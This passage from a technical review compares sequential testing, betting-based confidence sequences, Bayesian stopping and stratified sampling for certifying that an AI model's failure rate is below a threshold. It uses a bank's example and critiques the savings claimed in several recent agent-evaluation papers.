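| 1 in 1,250 | about 195,000 | 14,966 | 117,000 | 40% |

The table somewhat understates the savings in its upper rows. When p₁ is 1 in 10,000, a single failure lowers Λ by 2.3, so Λ often lands far below the lower limit, and the test misses only about 4% of the better models, although it was allowed to miss 10%.

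As p₁ approaches zero, a failure subtracts more, and at p₁ = 0 it subtracts an infinite amount, because a failure is impossible under that hypothesis. A pass then adds −ln(1 − ε). The evaluator therefore refuses certification at the first failure and certifies once the passes add up to ln(1/α), which takes 2,995 queries. This is the zero-failure rule, so the failure-free minimum is the SPRT for the most optimistic p₁. With Wald's own upper limit, the test would stop after 2,889 passes, fewer than that minimum, and a model with failure rate ε would be certified 5.6% of the time.

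The sequential probability ratio test helps evaluators most when their good models are only moderately better than the threshold. A fixed-sample test needs the most queries in this case, and the sequential test saves the largest share of them. Evaluators who screen many bad models also benefit, because the test rejects those models early. It saves very little on a model that almost never fails, because the zero-failure rule is already close to the best possible there.

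### Sequential tests for language-model agents

All of this also applies to agents, where one query is a whole task and may cost dollars instead of cents. Checking which error a published test controls also becomes important, because authors set up the hypotheses in opposite ways.

*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) presents software for checking whether an agent has become worse after a change to its prompt, tools or model. The null hypothesis is that the agent is good enough, with a pass rate of at least θ, and the alternative is that the rate has dropped to θ − δ or below, so α is the chance of failing a good agent and β is the chance of passing a bad one. For a certificate, the roles of α and β are reversed. The paper's standard settings of α = 0.05 and β = 0.10 give a pass verdict 90% confidence, and an evaluator who wants 95% must set β to 0.05. In the paper's fixed-sample verdict, which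 uses a confidence interval, α instead limits false passes.

The worked example has θ = 0.90 and δ = 0.10. Bhardwaj compares a fixed test of 109 trials with an SPRT that averages 52 trials for a good agent and 34 for one that has dropped to 80%. The figure of 109 is reasonable, since a one-sided normal approximation for rates of 90% and 80% gives 102. But the paper's formulas for the expected length of the SPRT give about 54 trials for both agents. That makes the saving for the worse agent about 50%, not the 69% Bhardwaj claims.

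Bhardwaj ran agents for online shopping, customer support and code generation on four models, with 25 repetitions for each of ten combinations of model and task. The SPRT stopped after 22 trials, compared with 100 for the fixed design, and lowered the mean cost of a check from $0.287 to $0.064. Bhardwaj reports this as a 78% reduction with identical guarantees. But every trial passed, so the SPRT stopped at the same count every time, and that count could have been calculated in advance. The experiment did not test whether the SPRT would catch a worse agent, and Bhardwaj leaves experiments with deliberately damaged agents to a later version of the paper.

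At 95% confidence, 100 passes in a row bound the agent's failure rate below 3.0%, while 22 bound it only below 12.7%. If 12.7% is good enough, a fixed design of 22 trials with no failures allowed would have needed no more trials. Each bound applies only to the single input that the trials repeat, because a scenario in *AgentAssay* is one fixed input and not a distribution of prompts.

The paper also proposes a riskier way to save trials. When an earlier version of the agent has already been tested, a "warm start" begins Λ at a value calculated from the old results and keeps the same limits. Bhardwaj warns that a change in the agent can inflate the error, but considers the effect small for up to 20 earlier trials. In this test, evidence for a good agent lowers Λ. With the settings of the worked example, though, 20 earlier passes start Λ at −2.36, already below the pass limit of −2.25, so the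 new version would pass without being run.

The null hypothesis in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) is that the success rate is at most p₀, and the alternative is that it is at least p₁. A certificate needs this setup because it makes α the probability of false certification. For p₀ = 0.85, p₁ = 0.95 and α = 0.05, the paper calculates from formulas that the SPRT needs roughly 58 sessions and a fixed sample needs 184. It does not measure this saving on agents.

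The sample size of 184 comes from Hoeffding's inequality and is for estimating a success rate to within 0.10 in either direction, whereas certification only requires deciding whether the rate exceeds 85%. To distinguish the threshold failure rate of 15% from a better rate of 5%, the exact binomial calculation gives a fixed design of 76 sessions with up to 6 failures allowed. This design certifies a model with a 15% failure rate 4.97% of the time and a model with a 5% failure rate 91% of the time. The normal approximation also gives 76 sessions.

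The figure of 58 sessions assumes that the test eventually certifies every good agent. If the test may miss 10% of them, as the fixed design nearly does, Wald's approximation gives about 47 sessions. The fair comparison is therefore 47 against 76, a saving of 38% rather than the 68% calculated from the published figures of 184 and 58. Most of the difference between the published figures comes from the choice of baseline, not from stopping early.

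The paper's second comparison, about 300 sessions against 18,445, exaggerates the saving further. The larger number is the sample size that Hoeffding's inequality gives for estimating a rate to within 0.01. By the paper's own formula, an SPRT would need about 7,500 sessions to distinguish a success rate of 86% from one of 85%. The figure of 300 fits a different case, in which an agent that never fails is tested against a failure threshold of 1 in 100, and the zero-failure rule needs 299 sessions. Bhardwaj and colleagues also caution that the SPRT does not protect a team that watches a dashboard and stops when the number looks good, and they propose a more flexible test for that situation.

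*AGENT-RISK* reports a saving in agent runs, but the SPRT did not produce it. Zhao and colleagues study an organisation that wants to tighten the gate that blocks an agent's risky actions. When the new gate refuses an action, the agent can try something else, and existing logs do not record what would happen next. The researchers therefore restored the sandbox's saved state at the point of refusal and reran only the rest of each affected episode. In a log of 7,200 episodes, the two gates they tested would have intervened in 14% and 41% of episodes.

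A gate was acceptable if exact one-sided 95% bounds put its harm rate at 25% or less and its success rate at 37% or more. The log alone was not enough to decide on either gate. With the reruns added, the rule approved one gate and did not approve the other, the same decisions it gave on live runs. With the log already available, the reruns took half as many agent calls as a live test large enough to reach both decisions 90% of the time. The size of that live test was calculated afterwards from the same data.

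The paper uses the SPRT theoretically, to explain why so few reruns can be enough. For the approved gate, the log showed only that the harm rate was between 10.0% and 45.1%, and the reruns put it at 15.8%. With α = 0.05 and β = 0.10, the lower bound from earlier in this section requires at least 95 live episodes on average to show that such a gate's harm rate is below the 25% limit. But among the unsettled episodes alone, the harm rate was about 16%, and it would have had to be 43% to push the total over the limit. Distinguishing 16% from 43% takes about 15 reruns on average, if the log's shares are known exactly and a restored episode behaves just like a live one.

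The second condition becomes critical when the threshold is low. Zhao and colleagues prove that no number of reruns can produce a reliable certificate if errors in restoring episodes could account for the whole gap between the true harm rate and the target. Across four comparisons, the live harm rate was 0.001 to 0.008 higher than the reruns indicated. These differences hardly matter against a limit of 25%, but the smallest is as large as the bank's entire threshold.

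## Confidence sequences, betting tests and Bayesian stopping

The SPRT keeps its false certification probability within α because the evaluator fixes the better rate and the limits before testing. Many evaluators instead watch an ordinary confidence bound while the queries run and stop when it looks good enough. This raises the false certification probability above 5%, and we can calculate by how much for the bank.

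Suppose the evaluator recomputes the one-sided Clopper-Pearson bound after every query and issues the certificate as soon as the bound falls to 1 in 1,000. The model can then pass at 2,995 queries with no failures, 4,742 with one, 6,294 with two, and so on. Used alone, each of these fixed designs has a 5% chance of passing a model whose true failure rate is 1 in 1,000. Accepting whichever succeeds first raises that chance above 5%, because the model can pass at any stage.

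| Evaluator gives up after | Chance that a model at the threshold has been certified by then |
|---|---|
| 2,995 queries | 5.0% |
| 4,742 queries | 7.6% |
| 7,752 queries | 10.8% |
| 10,511 queries | 12.8% |
| 16,959 queries | 16% |
| 25,495 queries | 19% |

These figures treat failures as a Poisson process. Over this range, doubling the length of the run adds four or five percentage points to the total, which has no ceiling below 100%. By the law of the iterated logarithm, a running average repeatedly strays from its true mean by more than any fixed number of standard errors, so an evaluator who kept testing and checking indefinitely would eventually certify every model at the threshold. Bhardwaj and colleagues' more flexible test allows for this kind of monitoring.

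### Betting against the threshold

The test takes the form of an imaginary betting game. The evaluator starts with a wealth of 1 and bets, query by query, that the model is better than the threshold. Before each query the evaluator chooses a stake λ. If X is 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass, the result multiplies the wealth by

1 + λ(ε − X).

A pass raises the wealth slightly, multiplying it by 1 + λε, and a failure lowers it, multiplying it by 1 − λ(1 − ε). For a model with failure rate p, the average multiplier is 1 + λ(ε − p). This is at most 1 when p is at or above ε, so no strategy for varying the stake can increase the expected wealth when betting on a bad model. The evaluator issues the certificate when the wealth reaches 1/α, which is 20 at 95% confidence.

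Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville published in 1939, limits how often this happens by luck. It applies to any nonnegative quantity W whose expected next value, given everything seen so far, never exceeds its present value (a supermartingale). If W starts at W₀, then for any level a,

Pr[W ever reaches a] ≤ W₀ / a.

To see why, suppose the bettor stops as soon as their wealth reaches 20. Their expected final wealth is still at most 1. Every run that reaches 20 ends with wealth of at least 20, so at most one run in twenty can reach it without pushing the average above 1.

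Unlike an ordinary bound, the 5% bound holds over the whole run, so the evaluator can look after every query, stop when the money runs out, and continue a month later from the same wealth. Statisticians call a running measure of evidence an e-process if it is never negative and its expected value at any stopping time is at most 1 under the hypothesis being tested. Betting wealth is the standard example. The same formula also works when the judge returns graded scores between 0 and 1.

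The game requires that a bad model, given all earlier verdicts, still fail the next query with probability at least ε, which is a weaker condition than full independence. Bhardwaj and colleagues stress that a correct overall rate is not enough. In their example, an agent has to succeed more than half the time, and a single coin toss determines the outcome of every mission. Each mission taken alone succeeds exactly half the time, yet the test certifies the agent in the 50% of runs where the coin lands on success. The bank could have a similar problem if a fault in its test harness made all responses pass with probability 99.9% and all fail otherwise. Each query would have a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, but the system would almost always be certified.

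### How much to bet

The stake cannot exceed 1/(1 − ε), or about 1.001 for the bank, because a larger one would let a failure push the wealth below zero. At this maximum, each pass multiplies the wealth by 1/(1 − ε), and a failure reduces it to zero permanently. Betting the maximum is therefore equivalent to the zero-failure rule, since the wealth reaches 20 only after 2,995 queries with no failures.

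With a stake of half the maximum, a pass multiplies the wealth by about 1.0005 and a failure halves it. The bank then needs 5,987 clean queries, plus about 1,386 more for each failure. The SPRT gives the same figures for a better rate of 1 in 2,000, and Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that the two processes are identical when the stake matches the better rate. For the bank, a stake of s times the maximum matches a better rate of (1 − s)ε.

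The betting test has no lower limit at which it refuses certification, so the half bet eventually certifies every model that fails 1 time in 2,000, whereas the SPRT missed 8% of them. The half bet needs an average of about 19,500 queries for such a model, compared with 16,800 for the SPRT. *The Certification Exponent* gives a minimum average for rules that must eventually certify such a model, and the half bet matches it exactly. No such rule therefore needs fewer queries on average than the fixed bet if the evaluator has guessed the failure rate correctly.

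A wrong guess leads to more queries or fewer certificates, but it does not add false certificates. Bhardwaj and colleagues checked their software by simulating 8,000 agents, each with a success rate exactly at the 80% threshold, over 500 missions. They tried six stakes, from 10% to 99% of the maximum. The highest false certification rate was 4.71%, below the permitted 5%.

Their estimate that a badly chosen stake slows the test by a factor of 28 is less convincing. It compares the shortest and longest mean times to certification, 14.6 and 403.9 missions, but these times come from agents at the threshold, so they describe how quickly false certificates arrive. Expected wealth growth ranks the stakes differently for an agent whose true success rate is 90%. A stake of half the maximum certifies it after roughly 80 missions on average, and the smallest stake takes roughly 260. With the largest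 stake, which was fastest in the simulation, the test loses 99% of its wealth at each failure and would certify this agent in fewer than a third of runs.

In another check, Bhardwaj and colleagues pushed the wealth over the limit at mission 14 and then fed the test 340 failures in a row. The certificate correctly stayed in place, because Ville's inequality bounds the probability that the wealth ever reaches the limit. An implementation that recalculates the decision from current wealth would wrongly withdraw the certificate. However, the guarantee concerns only the issuing of certificates, so it does not justify keeping an agent in service after such a run of failures.

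An evaluator who does not know how good the model is can divide the starting wealth among several bets, and the sum of their wealth is still an e-process. In the worst case, a bet that starts with a share w of the wealth has to grow by an extra factor of 1/w. If the evaluator puts half the wealth on the maximum bet and half on the half bet, a flawless model needs 3,530 queries, compared with 5,987 for the half bet alone. If a failure wipes out the wealth on the maximum bet, the half bet has to grow 40-fold on its own, which takes as many extra queries as one additional failure would.

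| Betting rule | Queries with no failures | Queries with one early failure | Average for a model that fails 1 time in 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum bet | 2,995 | never certifies | certifies only 22% of them |
| Half bet | 5,987 | 7,374 | 19,500 |
| Wealth split equally between the two | 3,530 | 8,759 | 21,900 |

The split also needs fewer queries than the half bet for very good models that occasionally fail. At a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, it averages about 5,400 queries, compared with 6,950 for the half bet. It should be a good compromise for evaluators who expect mostly strong candidates but want to keep testing a model after a failure.

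### Turning tests into intervals

So far the game has tested a single value, ε. To get an interval, the evaluator runs a separate game against every possible failure rate m between 0 and 1 and rules out each m whose game has reached a wealth of 1/α. The values that remain after each query form the interval. The game against the true rate p is fair, so the probability that the evaluator ever rules out p is at most α. The probability that every interval contains p is therefore at least 1 − α. A series of intervals with this property is called a confidence sequence.

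The bank needs only the upper end of the interval, so one game, against ε, is enough. With the same stakes and the same record, the wealth is higher against any m above ε than against ε, so an evaluator who rules out ε has also ruled out every larger value.

Voráček adjusts the stakes as data arrive. After each query, the method estimates the failure rate as (failures + ½) / (queries + 1) and bets as if that estimate were true. The wealth against a candidate rate m is the probability of the observed outcomes under these running estimates, divided by their probability under m. The added ½ keeps the estimate above zero, because with an estimate of zero the first failure would reduce the wealth to zero. Since the estimates do not depend on m, one pass through the data is enough for every candidate, and a binary search finds the ends of the interval.

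This flexibility requires many queries at the bank's threshold. With no failures, the wealth against ε grows as (1 − ε)^(−n), but learning reduces it by a factor of about √(πn), so the bank can certify the model only after about 8,060 clean queries. One failure raises this to about 11,350, and a model with half the threshold failure rate would need on the order of 50,000. Voráček's rule covers failure rates anywhere between 0 and 1, although the bank cares only about those below 1 in 1,000.

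### The price of unlimited checking

A more direct way to build a confidence sequence is to compute ordinary intervals repeatedly and divide the permitted error probability α among them. If the evaluator computes an interval after every query, the share for query t must shrink somewhat faster than 1/t, or the shares will add up to more than α. The resulting intervals are wider than necessary, with width proportional to √((ln(1/α) + ln t) / t).

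Voráček's remedy rests on the fact that an interval computed after t queries remains valid later and is only moderately out of date when the sample has doubled. The evaluator therefore recomputes it after 2, 4, 8, 16 queries and so on, and spends

α / (k(k + 1))

of the permitted error at query 2^k. These shares add up to exactly α. Because k is only the logarithm of the sample size, the term ln t in the width becomes ln ln t.

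No confidence sequence can improve on this rate. Under the law of the iterated logarithm, the running average keeps deviating from the true value by amounts proportional to √(ln ln t / t), and an interval that must always contain the true value has to be wide enough to cover those deviations. The ln ln t term grows slowly, from 2.1 at 3,000 queries to 2.6 at a million and 3.0 at a billion. At 95% confidence it is added to ln 20, which is 3.0.

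The constants matter more than the rate at the bank's scale. The current schedule allots an error probability of 0.027% to the check at 8,192 queries, where even a record with no failures is four queries too short to certify. The earliest the bank can certify is at 16,384 queries, with up to three failures allowed. But the bank knows that it cannot certify anything before 2,995 queries, so the error probability allotted to earlier checks is wasted. It could instead make its first check at 3,688 queries, use half of α there, and check again each time the number of queries doubles. That schedule allows no failures at the first check, one at 7,376 queries and five at 14,752.

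A single fixed bet avoids the iterated logarithm because its limit stays at 20 however long the test runs. However, it can fail to certify some good models. As in the SPRT, the half bet tends to lose wealth when the failure rate is between 1 in 1,386 and the threshold. The iterated logarithm is needed only if the evaluator wants to eventually certify every model below the threshold.

### Evidence from image classifiers

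The measured savings come mainly from randomized smoothing, where a decision counts as stable within a certain radius if one class wins a large enough share of the noisy copies of an input. As Voráček points out, the usual 100,000 copies per image make the chance of missing a clearly stable image far smaller than necessary. If the true share is 50% and the required share is 40%, 1,000 copies already reduce that chance to about 2 in a billion.

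Earlier researchers had tried to stop sampling sooner. Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers*, certified images in stages and reported that this cut the average certification time by a factor of up to 55. In the version that Voráček tested, the stages use 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 120,000 copies, and each stage may use a quarter of the permitted error. Dividing the error keeps the certificate valid, but the procedure can stop at only four points, and an equal split gives the small stages too little of the error. Chen and colleagues (2022) make a rough estimate first and use it to choose the final sample size. Voráček classes their scheme as a heuristic.

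Voráček compared the staged scheme with both confidence sequences on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. The task was to decide whether each image was stable at a given radius.

| Radius | Staged scheme (2021) | Doubling sequence | Betting sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,976 | 635 | 531 |
| 1.25 | 3,593 | 2,557 | 2,169 |
| 2 | 4,623 | 2,670 | 2,130 |

The betting sequence needed 73% fewer samples than the staged scheme at the smallest radius, 40% fewer at the middle one and 54% fewer at the largest. It also needed fewer samples than the doubling sequence at all three radii, although the betting sequence's theoretical width shrinks more slowly. For an interval narrower than 0.01, the two sequences needed about the same number of samples, just under 200,000, while the staged scheme needed 769,000.

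These results only partly carry over to the bank's problem. The saving depends on having many images far from the decision boundary, which a confidence sequence can settle in a few dozen samples. The requirements are also much looser than the bank's. If the noise had a standard deviation of 1, the value Voráček gives for this network, the leading class would have to win 69% of the copies for a radius of 0.5 and 97.7% for a radius of 2. Even the stricter case has a failure threshold of 2.3%, which is 23 times the bank's.

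### Confidence sequences built on Hoeffding's inequality

Several papers on language models build their sequences on Hoeffding's inequality, which is simpler than betting but inherits the weakness described earlier for fixed samples. Mohandas (2026), in *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models*, puts the same question to a model repeatedly until the hallucination rate for that question is clearly above or below a limit. After n answers, the interval extends on either side of the observed rate by

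√( ln(2 log₂(2n) / δ) / 2n ),

where δ is the permitted error. Mohandas states that these intervals hold for all n at once with probability at least 1 − δ.

The radius is too narrow for that claim. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability of error at sample size n by δ / log₂(2n). Even if the evaluator checks the result only after 1, 2, 4, 8, ... answers, the bounds are δ, δ/2, δ/3, δ/4, ..., and their sum grows without limit, so the usual proof fails. The claim is also false when the hallucination rate is exactly one half. In that case, by the Kolmogorov-Erdős-Feller test, a sharper form of the law of the iterated logarithm, the observed rate is certain to leave the stated band eventually, though perhaps only after an enormous number of answers.

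The reported experiments cannot have used the radius as printed, so they do not test it. Mohandas used a limit of 40%, at most 40 answers per question and δ = 0.05. With these settings, the formula needs at least 17 answers without a hallucination to approve a question, and at least 7 hallucinations in a row to reject one. The paper reports that all the easy questions passed after an average of 9.3 answers and all the hard ones failed after an average of 6.1, both below these minimums.

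Even with a correct proof, this kind of confidence sequence would be useless at the bank's threshold, because its radius falls to 1 in 1,000 only after about 3.4 million queries, even if every query passes.

Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, uses a wider radius that holds at all times, because the error probability allowed at query n is proportional to 1/n² and so has a finite sum. With this radius, the bank would need almost 19 million clean queries. The paper also compares Hoeffding's sequence with a betting sequence on tasks involving explanations of neural networks. One task was to show that a simplified network agrees with the original at least 90% of the time when the experimenter swaps some of their internal activations. For a simplification that agreed about 99% of the time, Hoeffding's sequence needed 1,141 runs and betting needed 64. On a task with graded scores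 in the language model GPT-2 Small, the figures were 1,875 and 102.

Asiaee summarises the gain as a factor of 10 to 30, but this again reflects a weak baseline. For a failure threshold of 10%, a fixed design with no failures allowed needs 29 runs. Asiaee's betting sequence caps the stake at 0.5, about half of what the threshold permits, so it cannot certify a model before run 62 even with no failures. For the bank, the same cap would require about 6,000 queries without a failure.

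Asiaee also tested coverage with 500 simulated evaluations per setting, including some settings in which the evaluator looked at the results constantly. Hoeffding's sequence contained the true value every time. The betting sequence did so in 93.0% to 100% of evaluations, which Asiaee describes as always at or above the nominal level. If that level was 95%, as in the paper's other experiments, 93.0% is about two standard errors below it. Chance could explain this, but the software is worth checking before anyone relies on it for a certificate.

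### Bayesian stopping

Bayesian statisticians, by contrast, hold that repeated checking needs no correction. They start from a prior, a probability distribution over the possible failure rates, and update it with each verdict to obtain the posterior. The posterior depends only on the prior and the likelihood of the verdicts, so the reason for stopping does not affect it, provided the evaluator decides to stop from the data alone. Two evaluators with the same prior and the same record should therefore reach the same conclusion, even if one planned the sample size and the other had no plan for when to stop.

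*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) relies on this principle for optstop, a tool from the UK AI Security Institute that shortens evaluations of language models. The tool fits a hierarchical model in which repeated answers are grouped by test item and items by task. It stops when the 97% credible interval (the range that holds 97% of the posterior) becomes narrower than a chosen width, which was 0.05 in the experiments. It can also stop when the interval has practically stopped shrinking.

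Pilditch tested the tool in nine settings, eight with 2,000 planned trials and one with 1,980, and let every run continue to the end to compare the full score with the score at the stopping point. The tool would have saved between 57% and 97% of the trials. The two scores differed by 0.006 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, which is a small difference for someone who wants to know roughly how well a model performs.

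However, an interval of width 0.05 is fifty times as wide as the bank's threshold, and early stopping is most dangerous at low rates. Before the first rare event occurs, the posterior concentrates near zero and looks precise. Pilditch's tool therefore multiplies the width by five when the estimated rate is below 1%. None of the nine settings triggered this safeguard, since the lowest score was about 5%. In a simple model with a uniform prior, even with the safeguard, the rule would stop after roughly 350 queries without an event, which bounds the rate only at about 1 in 100. The safeguard also applies only to rates near zero. If the bank recorded passes as 1 and failures as 0, its model would score 99.9% and the tool would not widen the interval.

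The Bayesian principle also does not guarantee that 97% intervals contain the true value 97% of the time for any particular model. Pilditch says that the tool guarantees the width of its intervals but not their coverage. In a simulation with moderate differences between items, intervals with a nominal level of 94% contained the true value about 80% of the time. Pilditch attributes the gap to small samples, so it does not measure the harm done by early stopping, but it does mean that the stated level cannot be treated as a certificate's confidence level.

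The two guarantees can differ widely, as the bank's problem shows. Suppose the bank adopts a uniform prior and certifies the model as soon as the posterior probability of a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 reaches 95%. After x failures in n queries, the posterior probability that the rate is above ε equals the chance of at most x failures in n + 1 queries at rate ε. For each number of failures, the Bayesian rule therefore stops one query sooner than the repeated Clopper-Pearson bound. A model at the threshold has the same 19% chance of being certified within about 25,500 queries.

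A Bayesian can accept this figure and still defend the rule. If the models came from the uniform prior, at least 95% of the certified ones would meet the threshold. Models exactly at the threshold are certified too often, but they are a tiny part of that population, and most of the bad models in it fail so often that they never come close to certification. The Bayesian would add that a decision about one model should depend on the probability that this model is safe, which α does not measure.

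The argument depends on the prior describing the models that apply for certification, and when failures are rare the data do little to correct a wrong prior. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 models fail 1 time in 10,000 and the other 100 fail 1 time in 1,000. An evaluator who knows these shares reaches a posterior probability of 95% that a model is one of the better ones after 830 clean queries. Of the models, 828 good ones and 44 bad ones pass all 830 queries, so 5% of the certificates are wrong, as the posterior implies. If the shares are reversed and the evaluator does not know it, the same rule certifies 92 good models and 392 bad ones. The evaluator cannot detect the mistake from a model's 830 clean queries, because they multiply the odds in favour of a better model by at most 2.3.

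Even a prior meant to be neutral can have a large effect. The Jeffreys prior, a common default for proportions, puts more weight near 0 and 1 than the uniform prior does. With it, the bank would reach 95% posterior probability after about 1,920 queries without a failure, but a model at the threshold would get through that many without a failure 15% of the time.

The case for controlling α is strongest when the people who rely on a certificate did not choose the prior. A developer who pays for the test has reason to propose an optimistic prior and to stop at a favourable moment, and a regulator may have no record of earlier models to correct that prior with. An e-process limits the chance of certifying any given bad model to 5%, whatever the mix of applicants. Pilditch's approach is easier to justify when a laboratory is allocating its own computing budget, because later tests will reveal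 a wrong estimate.

The two approaches can also be combined, because prior beliefs can guide the bets without weakening the guarantee. Suppose the bank is confident that its model almost never fails, and puts 90% of its starting wealth on the maximum bet and 10% on the half bet. If the model has no failures, the bank gets the certificate after 3,076 queries, only 81 more than the minimum. If the model fails once early on, the bank needs 11,975 queries, about 4,600 more than the 7,374 it would need with the half bet alone. The chance of certifying a model at the threshold stays at or below 5% even if the bank's confidence is misplaced.

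## Stratified sampling

The tests described so far draw each prompt from the whole distribution and save queries only by stopping early. In stratified sampling, the evaluator divides the prompts into groups, samples each group separately, and combines the results using the groups' known shares of the distribution. When a small group accounts for most of the failures, stratifying can make an estimate of the failure rate several times more precise, but it improves an upper bound on that rate much less.

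Suppose a simple text rule picks out the 5% of the bank's archived messages that mention another person. The bank can run the rule over the whole archive without calling the model, so it knows the weights of the two groups exactly. Suppose also that the model fails 1 time in 1,000 overall, and that the messages mentioning another person account for 95% of the failures. The model then fails on 1.9% of those messages and on 1 in 19,000 of the rest.

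If group j has weight w_j and failure rate p_j, and x_j of its n_j queries fail, the stratified estimate of the overall failure rate is

Σ w_j · x_j / n_j,

and its variance is

Σ w_j² · p_j(1 − p_j) / n_j.

The estimate is unbiased for any choice of groups and any sample sizes fixed in advance, as long as the evaluator draws at random within each group. A poor choice of groups or sizes makes it less precise.

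### Proportional and Neyman allocation

Proportional allocation gives each group a share of the queries equal to its weight. Compared with simple random sampling, it removes only the variance from differences between the groups' failure rates, Σ w_j(p_j − p)². For the bank this is 0.000017 out of a total of 0.000999, so proportional allocation reduces the variance by less than 2%. The reduction is small because most of the variance is within the groups. Even in the risky group, 98% of responses pass, so a message's group is a weak predictor of whether its response will fail.

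In 1934 Jerzy Neyman published the allocation that minimises the variance. It gives each group a share of the queries proportional to its weight times its standard deviation, w_j √(p_j(1 − p_j)). In the bank's example, these products are 0.00683 for the risky group and 0.00689 for the rest, so each group gets about half the queries, and the variance falls by a factor of 5.3.

| Share of queries in the risky group | Variance relative to simple random sampling | Queries to estimate the rate to within a fifth |
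|---|---|---|
| 5% (proportional) | 0.98 | 94,000 |
| 50% (Neyman) | 0.19 | 18,000 |
| 95% | 1.00 | 96,000 |
| 99% | 4.8 | 460,000 |

Neyman allocation never has a higher variance than proportional allocation. *Stratified Sampling for Quasi-Probability Decompositions* (2026), a paper on quantum computing, derives this from the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality. The advantage depends on how much the groups' standard deviations differ, and here they differ by a factor of 19.

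When failures are common, the strata's standard deviations are much closer together. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, grouped GPT-5.5's answers to the multiple-choice test MMLU-Pro by the model's stated confidence, then simulated 5,000 audits in which people checked only some of the answers. The model has to answer every question before the grouping, so this design saves labels but not model calls. GPT-5.5 answered 80.5% of the questions correctly. With 200 labels, the typical error of the estimate was 2.46 percentage points under proportional allocation and 2.41 under Neyman allocation with the true standard deviations. Simple random sampling would give about 2.8.

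Giving every group the same number of labels raised the error to 4.56 points, worse than using no groups. GPT-5.5 was highly confident in most of its answers, so equal allocation put most of the labels in small groups that hardly affect the total.

### Unknown group rates

Neyman allocation requires the groups' failure rates, which the evaluator is trying to estimate. *TS-Neyman* (2026) notes that in practice evaluators learn the standard deviations from the same samples they use for the estimate.

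Choi and colleagues suggest a pilot of ten labels per group. They estimate each group's rate with the same added ½ as Voráček's betting sequence, so the estimated standard deviation is above zero even if every pilot query passes. A pilot this small would usually be useless for the bank, because there is an 83% chance that all ten queries from the risky group pass. The two groups then look identical, and the rule falls back on proportional allocation.

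With 1,000 pilot queries per group, the bank would see about 19 failures in the risky group and probably none in the safer group. The same rule would then put about 25% of the remaining queries in the risky group and reduce the variance about fourfold. Estimating the rate to within a fifth would take roughly 24,300 further queries, or 26,300 with the pilot, which is more than the ideal 18,000 but far fewer than 96,000. The rate in the safer group would remain practically unknown, since failures there occur on average once in 19,000 queries.

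The pilot results can stay in the final estimate, but the evaluator must not simply pool them with the later ones. If the pilot happens to find few failures in a group, that group gets fewer further queries and the low result keeps a large weight, while a group with many pilot failures gets more queries, which dilute the high result. At low failure rates, pooling therefore underestimates the rate on average. Choi and colleagues avoid this by letting each pilot output represent only itself and using the second sample to estimate the failure rate among all the other outputs. In a very large archive, the pilot outputs are a negligible share of the total, so the pilot helps only with allocating the later queries.

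A wrong guess about the groups can make stratified sampling less precise than simple random sampling. Suppose the bank splits its queries equally because it expects the risky group to contain most failures, but the model fails 1 time in 1,000 in both groups. The variance is then 81% higher than with simple random sampling. To limit this increase, the bank can allocate half its queries proportionally and the other half by its best guess. Every group then gets at least half its proportional share, so the variance is at most double that of proportional allocation. If the guess is right, the variance still falls by a factor of 4.2.

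### From a precise estimate to an upper bound

A low variance means that the estimate would vary little over many repetitions, but it does not by itself give an upper bound on the failure rate. The usual bound adds a multiple of the estimated standard error to the estimate, which does not work when no failures are observed in a group. With 9,000 queries in each of the bank's groups, there is a 62% chance of observing no failures in the safer group. That group's estimated failure rate and standard error would then both be zero, as if the bank had proved that the 95% of its messages in that group never cause a disclosure.

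Hoeffding's inequality avoids this problem, but Choi and colleagues show that the width of its interval for a stratified estimate depends on Σ w_j²/n_j, which proportional allocation minimises. The bank's equal split makes this sum 81% larger than proportional allocation does. A failure-free record would therefore need 2.7 million queries instead of 1.5 million, although the same split reduces the true variance fivefold.

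A tighter method is to calculate a Clopper-Pearson bound U_j for each group and add the bounds up with their weights:

upper bound on the overall rate = Σ w_j · U_j.

The group bounds must all hold at once, so they share the permitted 5% error. With two groups, each gets 2.5%, and a group with no failures in n_j queries has a bound of about 3.69/n_j. If there are no failures, certifying the bank's model takes about 7,400 queries under either proportional or equal allocation. The best allocation for this method samples each group in proportion to the square root of its weight and needs about 5,300 queries. Simple random sampling needs 2,995. With ten groups and proportional allocation, the stratified method needs about 53,000 queries, because each group needs its own sample without failures.

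The method is wasteful because it allows for every group being at its upper limit at once. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (2026) describes a sharper approach by Spertus, Sridhar and Stark. They test every combination of group rates that would put the overall rate at the threshold, multiplying the evidence from the separate groups. In the betting version, the evaluator certifies the model only when the combined wealth against every combination has reached 20. This approach bounds only the overall rate, whereas separate bounds also provide a guarantee for each group, which a regulator may want if the groups are different kinds of customer.

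With no failures in any group, the joint test needs 2,995 queries under proportional allocation. Simple random sampling needs the same number, and no allocation needs fewer. The equal split needs about 5,700, because a bad model might have all its failures in the 95% group, which gets only half the queries.

### Groups with no observed failures

Stratification helps more when the model sometimes fails but its failure rate is below the threshold. Suppose the overall failure rate is 1 in 2,000, with 95% of the failures still in the risky group, and the bank sends 10,000 queries to each group. It would typically see 95 failures in the risky group and none in the other. The estimated overall rate is then 0.475 in 1,000, and the sum of the separate bounds is about 0.93 in 1,000, just low enough to certify.

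The safer group, which had no failures, accounts for 77% of the gap between the estimate and the bound. Its true contribution to the failure rate is 0.025 in 1,000, but 10,000 queries without a failure only limit that contribution to 0.35 in 1,000. More queries in the risky group would not lower this limit. The variance formula does not reflect this problem because it uses the safer group's true failure rate, while a certificate has to allow for every rate consistent with the data.

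In a typical run, one failure in the safer group raises the bound above the threshold. This design certifies the model about 70% of the time. A simple random sample of the same size allows 12 failures and certifies it 79% of the time. With most of the queries moved to the safer group, the stratified design certifies the model about as often as simple sampling does, so separate bounds offer no advantage here, even though the estimate is much more precise.

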